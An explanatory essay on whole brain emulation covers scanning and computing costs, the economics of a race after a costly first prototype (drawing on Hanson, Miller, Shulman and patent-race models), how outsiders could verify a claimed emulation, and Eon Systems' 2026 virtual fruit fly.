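# The race to build a brain emulation after a first, costly success

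## What is a brain emulation, and why would the first one be expensive?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a particular brain into a computer. A project would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, turn the scan into a working model, and run the model on a large computer. The running model is also called an emulation. A good one would think and act as the original brain would, with the same skills and memories. Nobody has yet made an emulation of a human brain, or a fully faithful one of any animal's brain.

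The debate over what would follow the first success goes back to November 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how suddenly machine intelligence might change the world. In *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), Hanson focused on emulations, which he then called "bots", as the case he understood best. He predicted that news of one working emulation, even a very expensive one, would draw enormous investment, so the leading project could hardly be much more than a year ahead. Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller each disputed parts of this picture. It rests on an assumption Hanson had stated in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), that emulations arrive before anyone can write human-level intelligence from scratch. If so, human minds stay scarce and productive, and a cheap copy of one is worth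 a great deal. Shulman questioned this in 2008 by asking when hand-written AI would enter Hanson's scenario. The pace of AI since then has made the assumption much harder to defend.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson's 1994 essay compares brain emulation to moving a program from one kind of computer to another. A programmer can do that without knowing what the program is for, as long as she knows the language it is written in. In a brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of neurons and the synapses through which they signal to each other. If researchers knew how each kind of neuron and synapse responds to its neighbours, and could find every one in a particular brain and record its state, a computer could calculate step by step what they would all do next. The emulation should then behave like the original brain, even if nobody could explain how it produces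 a thought.

Building a brain emulation takes a detailed scan of a brain, a model of how each kind of brain cell behaves, and enough computing power to run the emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines these requirements and remains the field's main reference. Bostrom later judged in his book *Superintelligence* that steady progress could make all three possible by very roughly mid-century, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book.

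Scanning at this level destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. Proofreading matters because nerve fibres are so long and thin. A fibre one millimetre long runs through 50,000 slices 20 nanometres thick, and a single tracing error can attach it to the wrong cell. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

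Neuron models range from simple to detailed. In the simplest common one, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, incoming signals build up a charge that slowly drains away. If the charge crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. A computer can simulate each neuron this way with 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of brain time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model tracks the separate flows of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane and needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations for the same millisecond. For more detail, modellers can divide each neuron into compartments, each with its own flows.

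A connectome does not supply the numbers that go into these models, such as how strongly one neuron excites another. Researchers get them by recording living brains. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found no animal in which anyone has recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once, and they think such a recording will never be possible in a human brain. Researchers building a human emulation would therefore have to infer much of what each cell does from its shape and chemistry. There is some evidence that this can work, since the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength.

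The same authors distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. An emulation's fidelity is how closely it matches the original, and a model can have the right kind of structure but poor fidelity.

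### From worm to human

The extent of the maps, as Zanichelli and colleagues give it, falls away quickly with the size of the brain.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map at the level of synapses | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten animals | Complete |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, both sexes | Complete |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1,700 of 120,000 neurons |
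| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | 104 of 16,000 neurons |

Biologists have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986, but it has not been enough to reproduce most of the animal's behavior. The best current model reproduces only its zigzag crawl and some simple sensing. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses, so signals often take routes that can't be predicted from the wiring. Researchers found this in 2023 when they stimulated neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs.

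Fly research has moved faster. The original worm team bought a computer to trace neurons, gave up on it after about two years and did the work by hand with coloured markers. For the male fly's brain, biologists at the Janelia Research Campus and computer scientists at Google left the tracing almost entirely to AI, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female fly's connectome into a running model of more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. They adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, which was the same throughout the model. They set it so that activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron of the fly's proboscis to about 80% of its maximum. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% agreed with experiment. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable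 number, but the tests centred on two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for grooming. The model's neurons don't fire until something stimulates them, and it leaves out most of the brain's slower chemical signalling.

Researchers have simulated larger brains than they have fully mapped. The Allen Institute and Japanese partners have simulated a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Fugaku supercomputer, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. They built it from general databases of cell types and connections because nobody has a full scan of a mouse's cortex. For the human brain, a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. The group estimated the wiring from brain imaging that divides the brain into blocks three millimetres wide. It gave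 each neuron some 600 synapses on average, which Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation ran at roughly 1/120 of natural speed, taking about ten hours to cover five minutes of brain activity. It was a test of the computers and did not reproduce a recognisable individual.

Funders are still supporting models of this looser kind. A Stanford initiative plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about the twin's usefulness and feasibility. Unless its makers also map a brain's wiring cell by cell, the twin will be a simulation in the sense above.

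### What a map costs

The best-known cost estimate for a mammal's connectome comes from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, on mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and use 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Proofreading, in which people correct the software's errors, would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, more than 95% of the total. That is between $100 and $300 for each of the brain's 70 million neurons. The whole project could take up to 17 years.

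That rate depends heavily on the type of neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 40 hours of labour for a single large neuron of the mouse cortex, or $400 at $10 an hour. But about 52 million of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where many cells are simpler and should cost less to check. Their rougher estimate for proofreading the whole brain, upwards of $1 billion, is lower than the $400 rate would imply.

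Asimov Press' later estimate for the entire map is about $100 million, over about five years. Three advances account for the drop:

- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size in a water-absorbing gel, so that ordinary light microscopes can do work that used to need electron microscopes.
- Protein barcodes, from the non-profit E11 Bio, give each neuron its own combination of marker proteins. Software can then match two pieces of one cell even across a gap in the images. In a trial on mouse tissue they made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.
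- PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, raised the speed of proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images, to about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

The PATHFINDER figure allows a rough check of the $100 million estimate. If the figure refers to hours of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres needs about 6.7 million hours, or $67 million at $10 an hour. So $100 million could be enough, if the other $33 million covers the rest of the work. But that total is about $1.40 per neuron, and the best price that Zanichelli and colleagues report from a recent project, on larval zebrafish, is roughly $100 per neuron. The barcode trial covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a whole mouse brain is some 45,000 times larger. The estimate is best read as what the new methods could achieve if they still work at a scale where nobody has tried them.

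A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. Even at $1.40 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost around $120 billion. Finishing within a decade would take about 30,000 of today's electron microscopes running in parallel. The cost per neuron is already far below the roughly $16,500 for the first worm mapped, and the cost of a human scan depends on how much further it falls.

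### How much computing a human brain needs

Estimates of the computing power an emulation needs are far less settled than those for scanning. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gave a range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. The range is wide because researchers disagree about how much biological detail a model must include before it behaves like the brain.

At the low end, simulating 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, at 4 to 40 operations per millisecond each, takes between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 operations per second. Using Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments, at a thousand operations per compartment per millisecond, raises the total to about 4 × 10^17. These figures exclude synapses, which often account for most of the computation. El Capitan, a supercomputer of a class that costs around $600 million, performs about 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second. For the five-compartment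 version, Zanichelli and colleagues envisage a machine closer to xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 AI processors with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second at lower precision.

At the top of the range, an emulation would need too much computing power for there to be a race. A requirement of 10^30 operations per second would take more than 500 billion El Capitans. The physicist Richard Jones thinks an emulation would have to follow individual molecules, and concludes that the project is infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that no foreseeable computer could run a brain at that level, but expect workable emulations to use coarser models. Experiments will have to settle who is right. Hanson's argument works only if the true requirement is in the lower part of the range.

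A brain emulation also needs to move data quickly between chips. Over two decades, the peak speed of processors has tripled every two years, while the speed at which data moves between chips has grown only 1.4-fold every two years. A brain model constantly passes signals between distant neurons, so a machine with a high enough peak speed may still run it slowly.

### Why the first success would be overbuilt

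No one knows which biological details an emulation can leave out. A team that leaves out too much may end up with something useless, and the failure will not show which omission caused it. Hanson suggested in 1994 that models that were almost good enough, but got something like the hormonal control of emotion wrong, would probably go mad. The safe course is to include every detail the budget allows, and in 2008 he made this the first priority of any project until it has an emulation that people can talk to.

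Costs become much easier to reduce once a team has one sane emulation. The team can remove a detail, run the model again and check whether the mind stays sane. Hanson expected such shortcuts to cut costs by several orders of magnitude fairly quickly, before further savings became hard to find. Teams would learn what to leave out mostly from a working emulation, which would be too late to make the first one cheap.

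Two things could weaken this reasoning. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying worms, fish and flies in full detail to learn which features matter before anyone attempts a mammal, and a human project that used those lessons could start with a simpler model. And if scanning were the last necessary technology to arrive, there might already be enough idle computers to make an emulation cheap to run from the start. Even so, an ambitious group would still have an incentive to try as soon as it could barely afford to succeed, rather than wait for prices to fall.

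In *Billion Dollar Bots*, his contribution to the 2008 debate, James Miller imagined such a group with $300 million to spend on computing. It could buy $300 million worth of hardware, or it could rent roughly $3 billion worth for a thousand hours. Miller supposed that a thousand hours would be enough, because the group only has to show that its emulation works. The implied rent is $300,000 an hour, at which the hardware would earn back its price in 10,000 hours, or a little under fourteen months of constant use.

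Miller guessed that this first emulation might think at a tenth of human speed. A thousand hours of machine time would then yield a hundred hours of thought, at $3 million an hour. That is plenty of time to hold long conversations and convince sceptics. But the emulation would be far too expensive to use as labour, since a lawyer who charges $300 an hour is ten thousand times cheaper. The price also covers only running the model, not the scan or the years of research behind it.

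His guess is reasonably consistent with later hardware. Three billion dollars would buy about five machines of El Capitan's class. Together they could run, at a tenth of normal speed, a brain that needs very roughly 10^20 operations per second at full speed, a rate near Colossus's theoretical peak.

Miller's emulation is a prototype that clearly works but costs far more to run than a human worker earns. A marketable emulation is cheap enough to hire out in place of a worker, after allowing for any difference in speed. By Miller's figures, the prototype costs about ten thousand times as much to run as a marketable emulation, and a project could build the prototype years before it had anything to sell.

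The project that makes the first prototype is the leader, and the projects trying to match it are its followers. The lag is the calendar time between the leader and a follower reaching the same stage. If the leader's prototype first holds a conversation in March and a rival's does the following January, the lag is ten months. The lag can change at later stages. The rival might reach a marketable emulation two years after the leader, or before it. Hanson's figure of about a year refers to the lag at the prototype stage.

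## Why would one costly success bring in so much money?

Hanson's account starts some years before anyone has a prototype. Investors begin to think an emulation may soon be possible, and each group estimates its chance of making one, given its budget and start date. In *Emulations Go Foom*, these investors want the exclusive right to make a marketable emulation, which Hanson thought would be worth many trillions of dollars.

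### Before any proof

If an attempt costs $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of winning that right, the winner must earn $100 trillion for the gamble to break even. Hanson thought an attempt at this price might already make sense for society as a whole, but he saw two reasons why nobody would pay for it. A successful investor would probably keep only a small fraction of the total benefit. And no group with a trillion dollars to direct would believe the project was feasible, because so many clever-looking people make wild claims.

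If a project costs $1 billion and has a 1% chance of success, the winner needs to earn only $100 billion for the attempt to break even. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try at that price, even if they thought the first emulations would be very expensive and imitators would probably profit more. If 36 projects each had an independent 1% chance, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one succeeded. In practice their chances would be closely linked, because all 36 would fail if every scanner were still too coarse or every neuron model omitted the same essential chemistry.

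Hanson expected most of these projects to fail within a decade, since few investors put up with losses for longer. Later groups can learn from each failure what to avoid, but each failure also makes the whole field look worse. *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that do not know how hard an innovation is. As time passes without success, the firms grow more pessimistic, cut their research and may leave the race. Confidence can fall quickly. Suppose investors start with a 10% belief that present methods can produce an emulation at all, and think that, if the methods can, the existing projects together have about a 40% chance of success each year. After five years without success, a consistent investor would put the chance that the methods can work below 1%.

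Present spending is far below what Hanson described. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a post on an internet forum, puts funding specific to emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, with fewer than 500 people working on the problem. A serious attempt may also cost well over $1 billion. The post quotes an estimate by Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on the field, that a first human emulation by the late 2040s would cost tens of billions of dollars. His estimate has very wide margins of error and is conditional on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons. At $30 billion, a 1% chance of winning is worth the money only if the winner can expect to earn $3 trillion.

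In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) gave a general reason why investors wouldn't wait until the odds improve. Hardly anyone owns the long-term right to undertake a particular investment project, such as colonising the moon or developing a new kind of car. If there is little point in trying long after others have tried, somebody will start as soon as the project promises an ordinary return. The race to be first destroys the extra value that everyone could have had by waiting.

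For example, a 1% chance at a $1 trillion prize is worth $10 billion. If an attempt costs $40 billion today and the cost halves every two years, it breaks even in four years. In eight years it would cost $2.5 billion and leave an expected profit of $7.5 billion, but only if nobody else had started in the meantime. Since no group can reserve the project, someone will probably start in year four, and some may start earlier. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, Miller argued that the makers of the first emulation would be sure of a place in the history books, and that firms and rich individuals would accept a large loss for it.

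### What proof changes

A working prototype raises everyone's estimate of the chance that an emulation can be made. A simple model of entry shows how strongly this could affect investment. Let *V* be what the winner earns, *C* the cost of an attempt, and *q* the chance that anyone can succeed. Suppose *n* projects enter on equal terms, and that exactly one of them wins if success is possible. Each project then has a chance *q*/*n* of the prize, so its expected profit is

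*qV*/*n* − *C*.

As long as this is positive, another project has a reason to enter. Entry stops when *n* = *qV*/*C*.

With a prize of $1 trillion and a cost of $1 billion per attempt, a *q* of 1% supports 10 projects. If news of a prototype raises *q* to 50%, the same prize supports 500 projects, and total spending rises from $10 billion to $500 billion. Total spending, *nC*, equals *qV* at the stopping point, so it doesn't depend on the cost of an attempt. Cheaper attempts just bring in more projects. Because the projects together spend as much as the chance of the prize is worth, as a group they expect no profit above an ordinary return. This is another form of Hanson's burning-up argument.

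A *q* of 50% after the news allows for the possibility that the report is false, or that the prototype works but later versions never become cheap enough to sell. The assumption that all projects enter on equal terms is more questionable, because one of them already has a prototype. Suppose the leader has a chance *p* of keeping the whole prize even if others can make emulations too. The followers then compete for what remains, and the number that enter is (1 − *p*)*qV*/*C*. If *p* is 90%, 50 followers enter, which is still five times the number of projects before the news. Entry falls back to 10 only if *p* reaches 98%.

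Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modeled a race between firms that don't know how difficult the research is. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, it pulls ahead, which lowers a firm's chance of winning. But the rival's success may also show that the work is easier than the firm had feared, which Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" Either effect can be larger. Before a first emulation, investors are deeply unsure whether emulation is possible at all, so the encouraging effect should be unusually strong. If everyone already knew the method would work, news of a rival's progress would mostly be discouraging.

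The jump in *q* may be less sudden than the example suggests. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible histories of the technology, with computing budgets between $1 million and $1 billion. He took about $1 million as the cost at which an emulation begins to compete with human workers. Computing power was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of his scenarios, though he stresses that such percentages depend heavily on his own guesses. The scenarios in which computing power arrives last are the ones with an expensive first emulation. Sandberg expects plenty of warning in them, because researchers would emulate smaller animals before they could afford to emulate a human. A convincing mouse emulation would raise *q* well before anyone had a human prototype. Some followers would then already have staff and equipment when the prototype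 appeared, and the news would bring in less new money.

The money could arrive within months of the news, but turning it into laboratories that can repeat the result would take much longer. There are too few specialists today for each of five hundred new projects to hire even one. According to the 2026 forum post, the field could not absorb even $1 billion quickly, because hiring, training and building laboratories take years. If competition for staff and microscopes pushed the cost of an attempt to $10 billion, the same $500 billion would support only 50 projects.

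The formula's prediction also depends on the assumption of a single winner. If the second and third projects to succeed also earn large profits, more followers will enter than the formula predicts. If they all sell the same service and drive its price down towards its cost, the total prize will shrink and fewer will enter. Hanson's remark that imitators may do better than pioneers suggests more entry after the first success and less before it.

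### Expecting the price to fall

The prototype itself earns nothing, so investors have to believe that later emulations will be much cheaper. Miller appealed to Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing to become cheaper, and predicted that once one emulation existed, everyone would expect the cost to fall until emulations transformed society. People would act on this expectation years before emulations had much economic weight. Miller suspected that governments would spend trillions of dollars on crash programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, because each would see great benefits in winning the race.

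The value of the prize to a private investor today depends on how long it takes for the cost of running an emulation to fall. By Miller's figures, running the prototype costs about ten thousand times too much. If computing halves in price every two years and nothing else improves, closing that gap takes about 27 years. An investor who requires a 10% annual return would then value a $1 trillion prize at about $76 billion today. But if teams can also make the emulation a thousand times more efficient, as Hanson's "several orders of magnitude" would allow, cheaper computing has to supply only the remaining factor of ten. That takes about seven years, and the prize is worth about $510 billion today. With *q* at 50% and attempts at $1 billion each, the slow path supports 38 projects and the fast one more than 250.

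So Miller's trillions depend on governments having other reasons to spend, or on investors sharing Hanson's optimism about shortcuts. A government that fears losing military or economic power to a rival does not discount the prize as a pension fund would. Private research spending is also no longer as limited as Hanson's trillion-dollar example suggests. The 2026 forum post puts current AI investment at hundreds of billions of dollars, comparable to the $500 billion in the entry example. Some of these investors have already shown that they will back an uncertain machine-intelligence project.

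In a reply to Shulman, Miller also addressed the worry that a follower might run out of money while the leader earned more and more. He compared a firm that can make cost-effective emulations with one that can't yet. The first firm gets more revenue from each dollar it spends, but the second can still raise as much capital as it wants if it expects a long-term profit after allowing for what its money could earn elsewhere.

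Shulman accepted this only if lenders can count on courts to enforce contracts and on governments not to seize the technology. A firm that became powerful enough could ignore its creditors, who would then have to trust it to repay them. These are demanding conditions for a technology that might overturn the economy. Investors need the follower to succeed, and they need the law to protect their shares afterwards. But the leader's investors face the same risk, and it is smallest in the early period, when the only emulation is too expensive to do much.

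### How hard each project would try

The cost of an attempt is fixed in the entry formula, but a real project can spend more to succeed sooner. Economists have studied this choice in models of patent races, in which firms compete for a prize that goes to the first to make a discovery.

In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, each of *n* identical firms makes one payment, *x*, at the start. The payment buys a constant chance of success per unit of time, *h*(*x*). Let *a* be the combined success rate of the firm's rivals and *r* the rate at which it discounts future income. Loury's prize is a perpetual stream of income. If *V* is its total value on the day of discovery, the firm's expected profit is

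*Vh*(*x*)/(*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*) − *x*.

The fraction is the firm's success rate divided by the combined effect of its rivals, the chance that it has already succeeded and the discounting of delayed income, all of which count against a late discovery. As the number of firms rises, each spends less, because its one-time payment is less likely to earn a return. But the firms' combined success rate rises, so the discovery comes sooner.

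Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed how the firms pay. Each pays a fixed cost *F* at the start and then *x* per year until somebody wins. Expected profit becomes

(*Vh*(*x*) − *x*)/(*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*) − *F*.

Now each firm spends more as rivals enter. This follows from the condition for maximum profit, which can be rearranged as *h*′(*x*)(*V* − *W*) = 1, where *h*′(*x*) is the extra success rate from another dollar a year and *W* is the value of still being in the race. A firm that wins today receives *V* but gives up *W*, so it gains *V* − *W*. More rivals lower *W*, which increases that gain.

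A numerical example shows the size of these effects. Take a $1 trillion prize, a 10% discount rate and no fixed cost. Let the success rate be 1% a year for $1 billion and rise with the square root of spending, so that $100 billion buys 10% a year. Solving the two models gives these results:

| Number of projects | One payment each | Average wait for a winner | Yearly payment each | Average wait for a winner |
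|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $112 billion | 4.7 years | $19 billion | 11.5 years |
| 10 | $39 billion | 1.6 years | $23 billion | 2.1 years |

The one-time and yearly sums aren't directly comparable, since a yearly payment has to be repeated to keep the success rate up. Going from two projects to ten cuts spending per project by almost two-thirds in Loury's model and raises it by about a fifth in Lee and Wilde's, but the wait becomes much shorter in both. An emulation project would have both kinds of cost. It would pay for microscopes and brain scanning mostly in advance, and for staff and rented computers as long as the work continues. Either way, extra rivals should make the next success come sooner, as long as new projects can find people and equipment.

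Loury also found that firms in such a race spend more than is best for society, because each ignores that part of its gain comes at its rivals' expense. In the example with ten one-time payments, a single owner of all ten projects would spend about $9 billion on each instead of $39 billion. The average wait would be 3.3 years instead of 1.6, but the owner would save about $300 billion. Loury found that too many firms also enter the race if research has increasing returns at first, so that a small laboratory is inefficient. Lee and Wilde's change to the payments overturns neither conclusion.

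The finding that the race leads to over-investment assumes that the prize equals the discovery's value to society, but the investors in Hanson's scenario expect to keep only a small part of that value. If the prize were a tenth of it, the best spending for society in the same example would be about $53 billion per project, more than the race produces. Harm to people outside the race would lower that figure. The models therefore support Hanson's prediction of heavy spending better than they support any judgement that the spending would be wasteful.

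### Could a visible lead put followers off?

In both models, no firm can get ahead. A laboratory that has worked for ten years has the same chance of success tomorrow as one that opened this morning with the same budget. But a project with a working prototype is plainly ahead, and according to a well-known argument, its rivals should then give up.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which a firm's success rate grows with its experience. Two firms pay the same running cost, and one starts slightly earlier. A firm racing alone can expect a profit, but both firms can expect to lose money if both keep going until the discovery. If both continued, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even against a competitor. It would then never quit, so the follower would have to. Both firms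 can foresee this, so the follower drops out at the start, however short the leader's head start, even though discovery is partly luck and the follower might have won.

The argument that news of a prototype could drive out all the other projects assumes that two firms can't both expect a profit while both continue. If they can, each does better by staying in. With a $1 trillion prize and attempts costing $1 billion each, the second project is far from the point where it would expect a loss, but the five-hundredth is close to it. With free entry, projects keep joining until the latest ones barely break even, and a small disadvantage would drive those out. If an attempt costs $30 billion, the same prize supports only about 17 projects at a *q* of 50%, so the news would discourage projects much closer to the leader.

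Followers also stay in the race when they have a chance of overtaking the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues modeled this as a race with two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. A firm that is behind in the first stage may still finish it first by luck. Emulation has a similar structure, with the prototype as the preliminary invention and a marketable emulation as the final one. In the model, though, the rival may give up as soon as the preliminary invention becomes public, which is when Hanson expects a lot of money to come in.

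Whether followers keep spending after the first success depends on what a second prototype would be worth. If two firms reach the second stage, and each has a success rate θ and pays *c* per year, Fudenberg and colleagues' formula gives each an expected profit of (θ*V* − *c*)/(*r* + 2θ). With a prize *V* of $1 trillion, a success rate of 20% a year, running costs of $10 billion a year and a discount rate *r* of 10%, a second prototype is worth $380 billion. A follower spending $10 billion a year to build one should carry on if its chance of success is above about 2.6% a year. Hanson believes rivals would be only about a year behind, which implies a far higher chance, and news of the first success would raise it by showing that a prototype can be built.

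A follower's prospects are much worse in the third model, where research involves no luck. Each firm advances one step per period at low cost or two at high cost, and sees its rival's moves one period late. A follower one step behind may sprint to catch up before the leader notices. If it is two steps behind, it drops out, however large the prize. A larger prize makes firms fight harder only when they are level or one step apart. As the delay shrinks to zero, even a one-step lead becomes enough to end the contest.

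This model fits emulation badly in one respect, because nobody can tell in advance which shortcuts will damage the mind, so luck would matter a great deal. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a follower can expect a profit if discovery is uncertain enough and rivals see each other's work late enough. But the model fits quite well in another respect, because the leader can already test shortcuts on a working emulation and its followers can't. The more that experience helps in the second stage, the less a second prototype is worth. The $380 billion in the example is too high because it was calculated as if both firms were equals once they reached that stage.

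These models leave out the possibility that a follower learns how the leader did it. A rival that picks up even part of the method is more likely to catch up than it would be from its own experience alone. The models also leave out governments that stay in the race because they fear the winner. Both factors make it less likely that a prototype would scare off every rival. A follower is most likely to give up if it is privately funded, faces high costs and has good evidence that the leader is about to reach the market.

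### The prize if other machines can do the work

All this depends on *V* being very large, which in turn depends on Hanson's assumption that no other form of machine intelligence arrives first. Under that assumption, an emulation's owner can charge almost as much as human workers earn, but if AI already does the same work for less, the owner can charge no more than the price of the AI.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the difference in detail. An emulation would need about 20,000 advanced AI chips, which together would cost roughly $40,000 an hour, and it might run at up to five times human speed. An hour's worth of human thought would then cost between $8,000 and $40,000. That is far below Miller's $3 million, but 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour that the post assumes for a senior knowledge worker. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies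 of a leading AI model at once.

A thousandfold gain in efficiency would cut the cost of running the emulation to between $8 and $40 an hour. Such a gain isn't absurd, since the post cites a central estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's work that is about a thousand times lower than its figure for a biological simulation. In Hanson's world, an emulation this cheap would be immensely valuable. The post argues that it would still lose to AI built for the job, because a faithful copy includes all the features of the brain that don't help with the work. Evolution shaped the brain under tight physical limits, and much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought.

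AI could also make an attempt cheaper. In the post's forecast, very advanced AI would make proofreading almost free and take over much of the design of experiments. But scanning a brain would remain physical work, and the post's estimate is still $1 billion to $2 billion for the microscope components needed to scan one human brain in a year, plus thousands of workers at the peak. So an attempt would still cost billions, while the prize could fall much further. If AI cut a $1 trillion prize by 99%, to $10 billion, a proof that raised *q* to 50% would support five projects at $1 billion each, or none at $30 billion each. Before the proof, with *q* at 1%, the full prize supported ten projects at $1 billion each.

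Some demand for emulations would remain because certain uses require a particular person, with that person's memories and values, and no cheaper machine can replace an emulation there. Sandberg mentions immortality as one possible consequence of emulation, depending on one's philosophical outlook. People who see it that way might pay a great deal to be copied, and their willingness to pay would not depend on wages. But this market would at first be much smaller than the market for all human labour, and a prototype would have to convince customers that the copy was really them.

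## Would the news be believed, and could it be kept secret?

News of a prototype brings in money only if investors believe it. The increase in *q* from 1% to 50% in the entry example assumes that they do. But the investors hearing about the first real success would be the same ones Hanson described as surrounded by wild claims, so they might doubt it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of the damage false claims can do. Suppose investors start with a 1% belief that present methods can produce a human emulation. If the methods work, somebody is sure to announce a success this year. If they don't, there is still a chance *f* that somebody announces one through error, exaggeration or fraud. After an announcement, investors should put the chance that the methods work at

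0.01/(0.01 + 0.99*f*).

If *f* is 1%, the result is about 50%, and a $1 trillion prize supports 500 projects at $1 billion each, as before. If *f* is 50%, the result is only 2%, which supports 20 projects, compared with 10 before the announcement. To attract more projects, the leader needs a demonstration that false claimants can't match. If a real emulation would always pass some test and only 1% of false claims would, a pass raises the 2% to about 67%.

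### What could outsiders check?

Hanson counted a project as successful once people could talk to its emulation and found it "clearly sane and cooperative". This was a demanding standard in 2008, when no computer program could hold a long, sensible conversation. Language models now do so routinely, and a dishonest project could pass one off as an emulation.

In the same debate, Shulman suggested that a secretive project could prove itself to a possible backer by having an emulation, running a thousand times faster than a person, write complex, original text moments after a request. That would no longer be evidence of an emulation, because any commercial chatbot can write such text as quickly.

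Someone who only wanted to hire the machine might not care what produced its answers, but an investor in a rival project would care a great deal, because there is no point in copying the leader's scanning and modelling methods if the answers came from a language model.

Memory offers a better test, because a language model could not reliably produce details missing from its training data. Before the scan, which destroys the brain, a volunteer could describe a few hundred private memories to an independent examiner, who would keep them from the project until the emulation was running. Relatives could add questions. A pass would be strong evidence, unless the project had secretly interviewed the volunteer too. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a low-fidelity copy might lose many memories and still do valuable work.

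The examiners would also need to test the emulation again on a later day. One recent critic of emulation research argues that a model of the brain's fast electrical signals alone might match a person for thirty seconds but not for ten minutes. Learning and lasting memories depend on slower changes inside cells, so an emulation without those changes could hold a pleasant conversation one day and not remember it the next.

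By Miller's figures, ten hours of questioning would cost $30 million and take more than four days of machine time. His imagined group could afford ten such examinations if it did nothing else.

None of this works for an animal. A fly can't describe its past, and experimenters usually know nothing about the past of the particular fly they scanned, so they have to compare the model's behaviour and neural activity with recordings from living flies. This comparison is a thorough test for a small brain but is probably impossible for a whole human brain. Lay people could judge a talking emulation at least partly for themselves, but they would have to rely on specialists to judge an emulated fly.

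### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a short video on X. A virtual fly walks around a sandy arena looking for banana slices, stops to clean itself when dust gathers on it, and then eats. A cloud of dots shaped like a fly's brain flickers beside it. Wissner-Gross presented this as the first emulation of a whole brain to produce several behaviours in a body. *The First whole-brain emulation* (Clark, 2026) quotes him telling viewers that they were watching a copy of a biological brain, and that a mouse was now a question "of scale, not of kind".

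Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, was blunter in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), calling the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". An upload, in this sense, is an emulation that carries a particular individual over into a computer. Andregg acknowledged that the team could not trace the neurons that drive the fly's muscles, because nobody had scanned its body, and that the model could not form long-term memories. He thanked Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, among other advisers.

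Two days later, Eon Systems explained its method in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had combined parts that other researchers had already published. The brain was the integrate-and-fire model that Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, built with colleagues in 2024. Eon put the model's size at about 140,000 neurons, while The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported more than 125,000. A second model supplied the activity of the visual system. The body was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real one.

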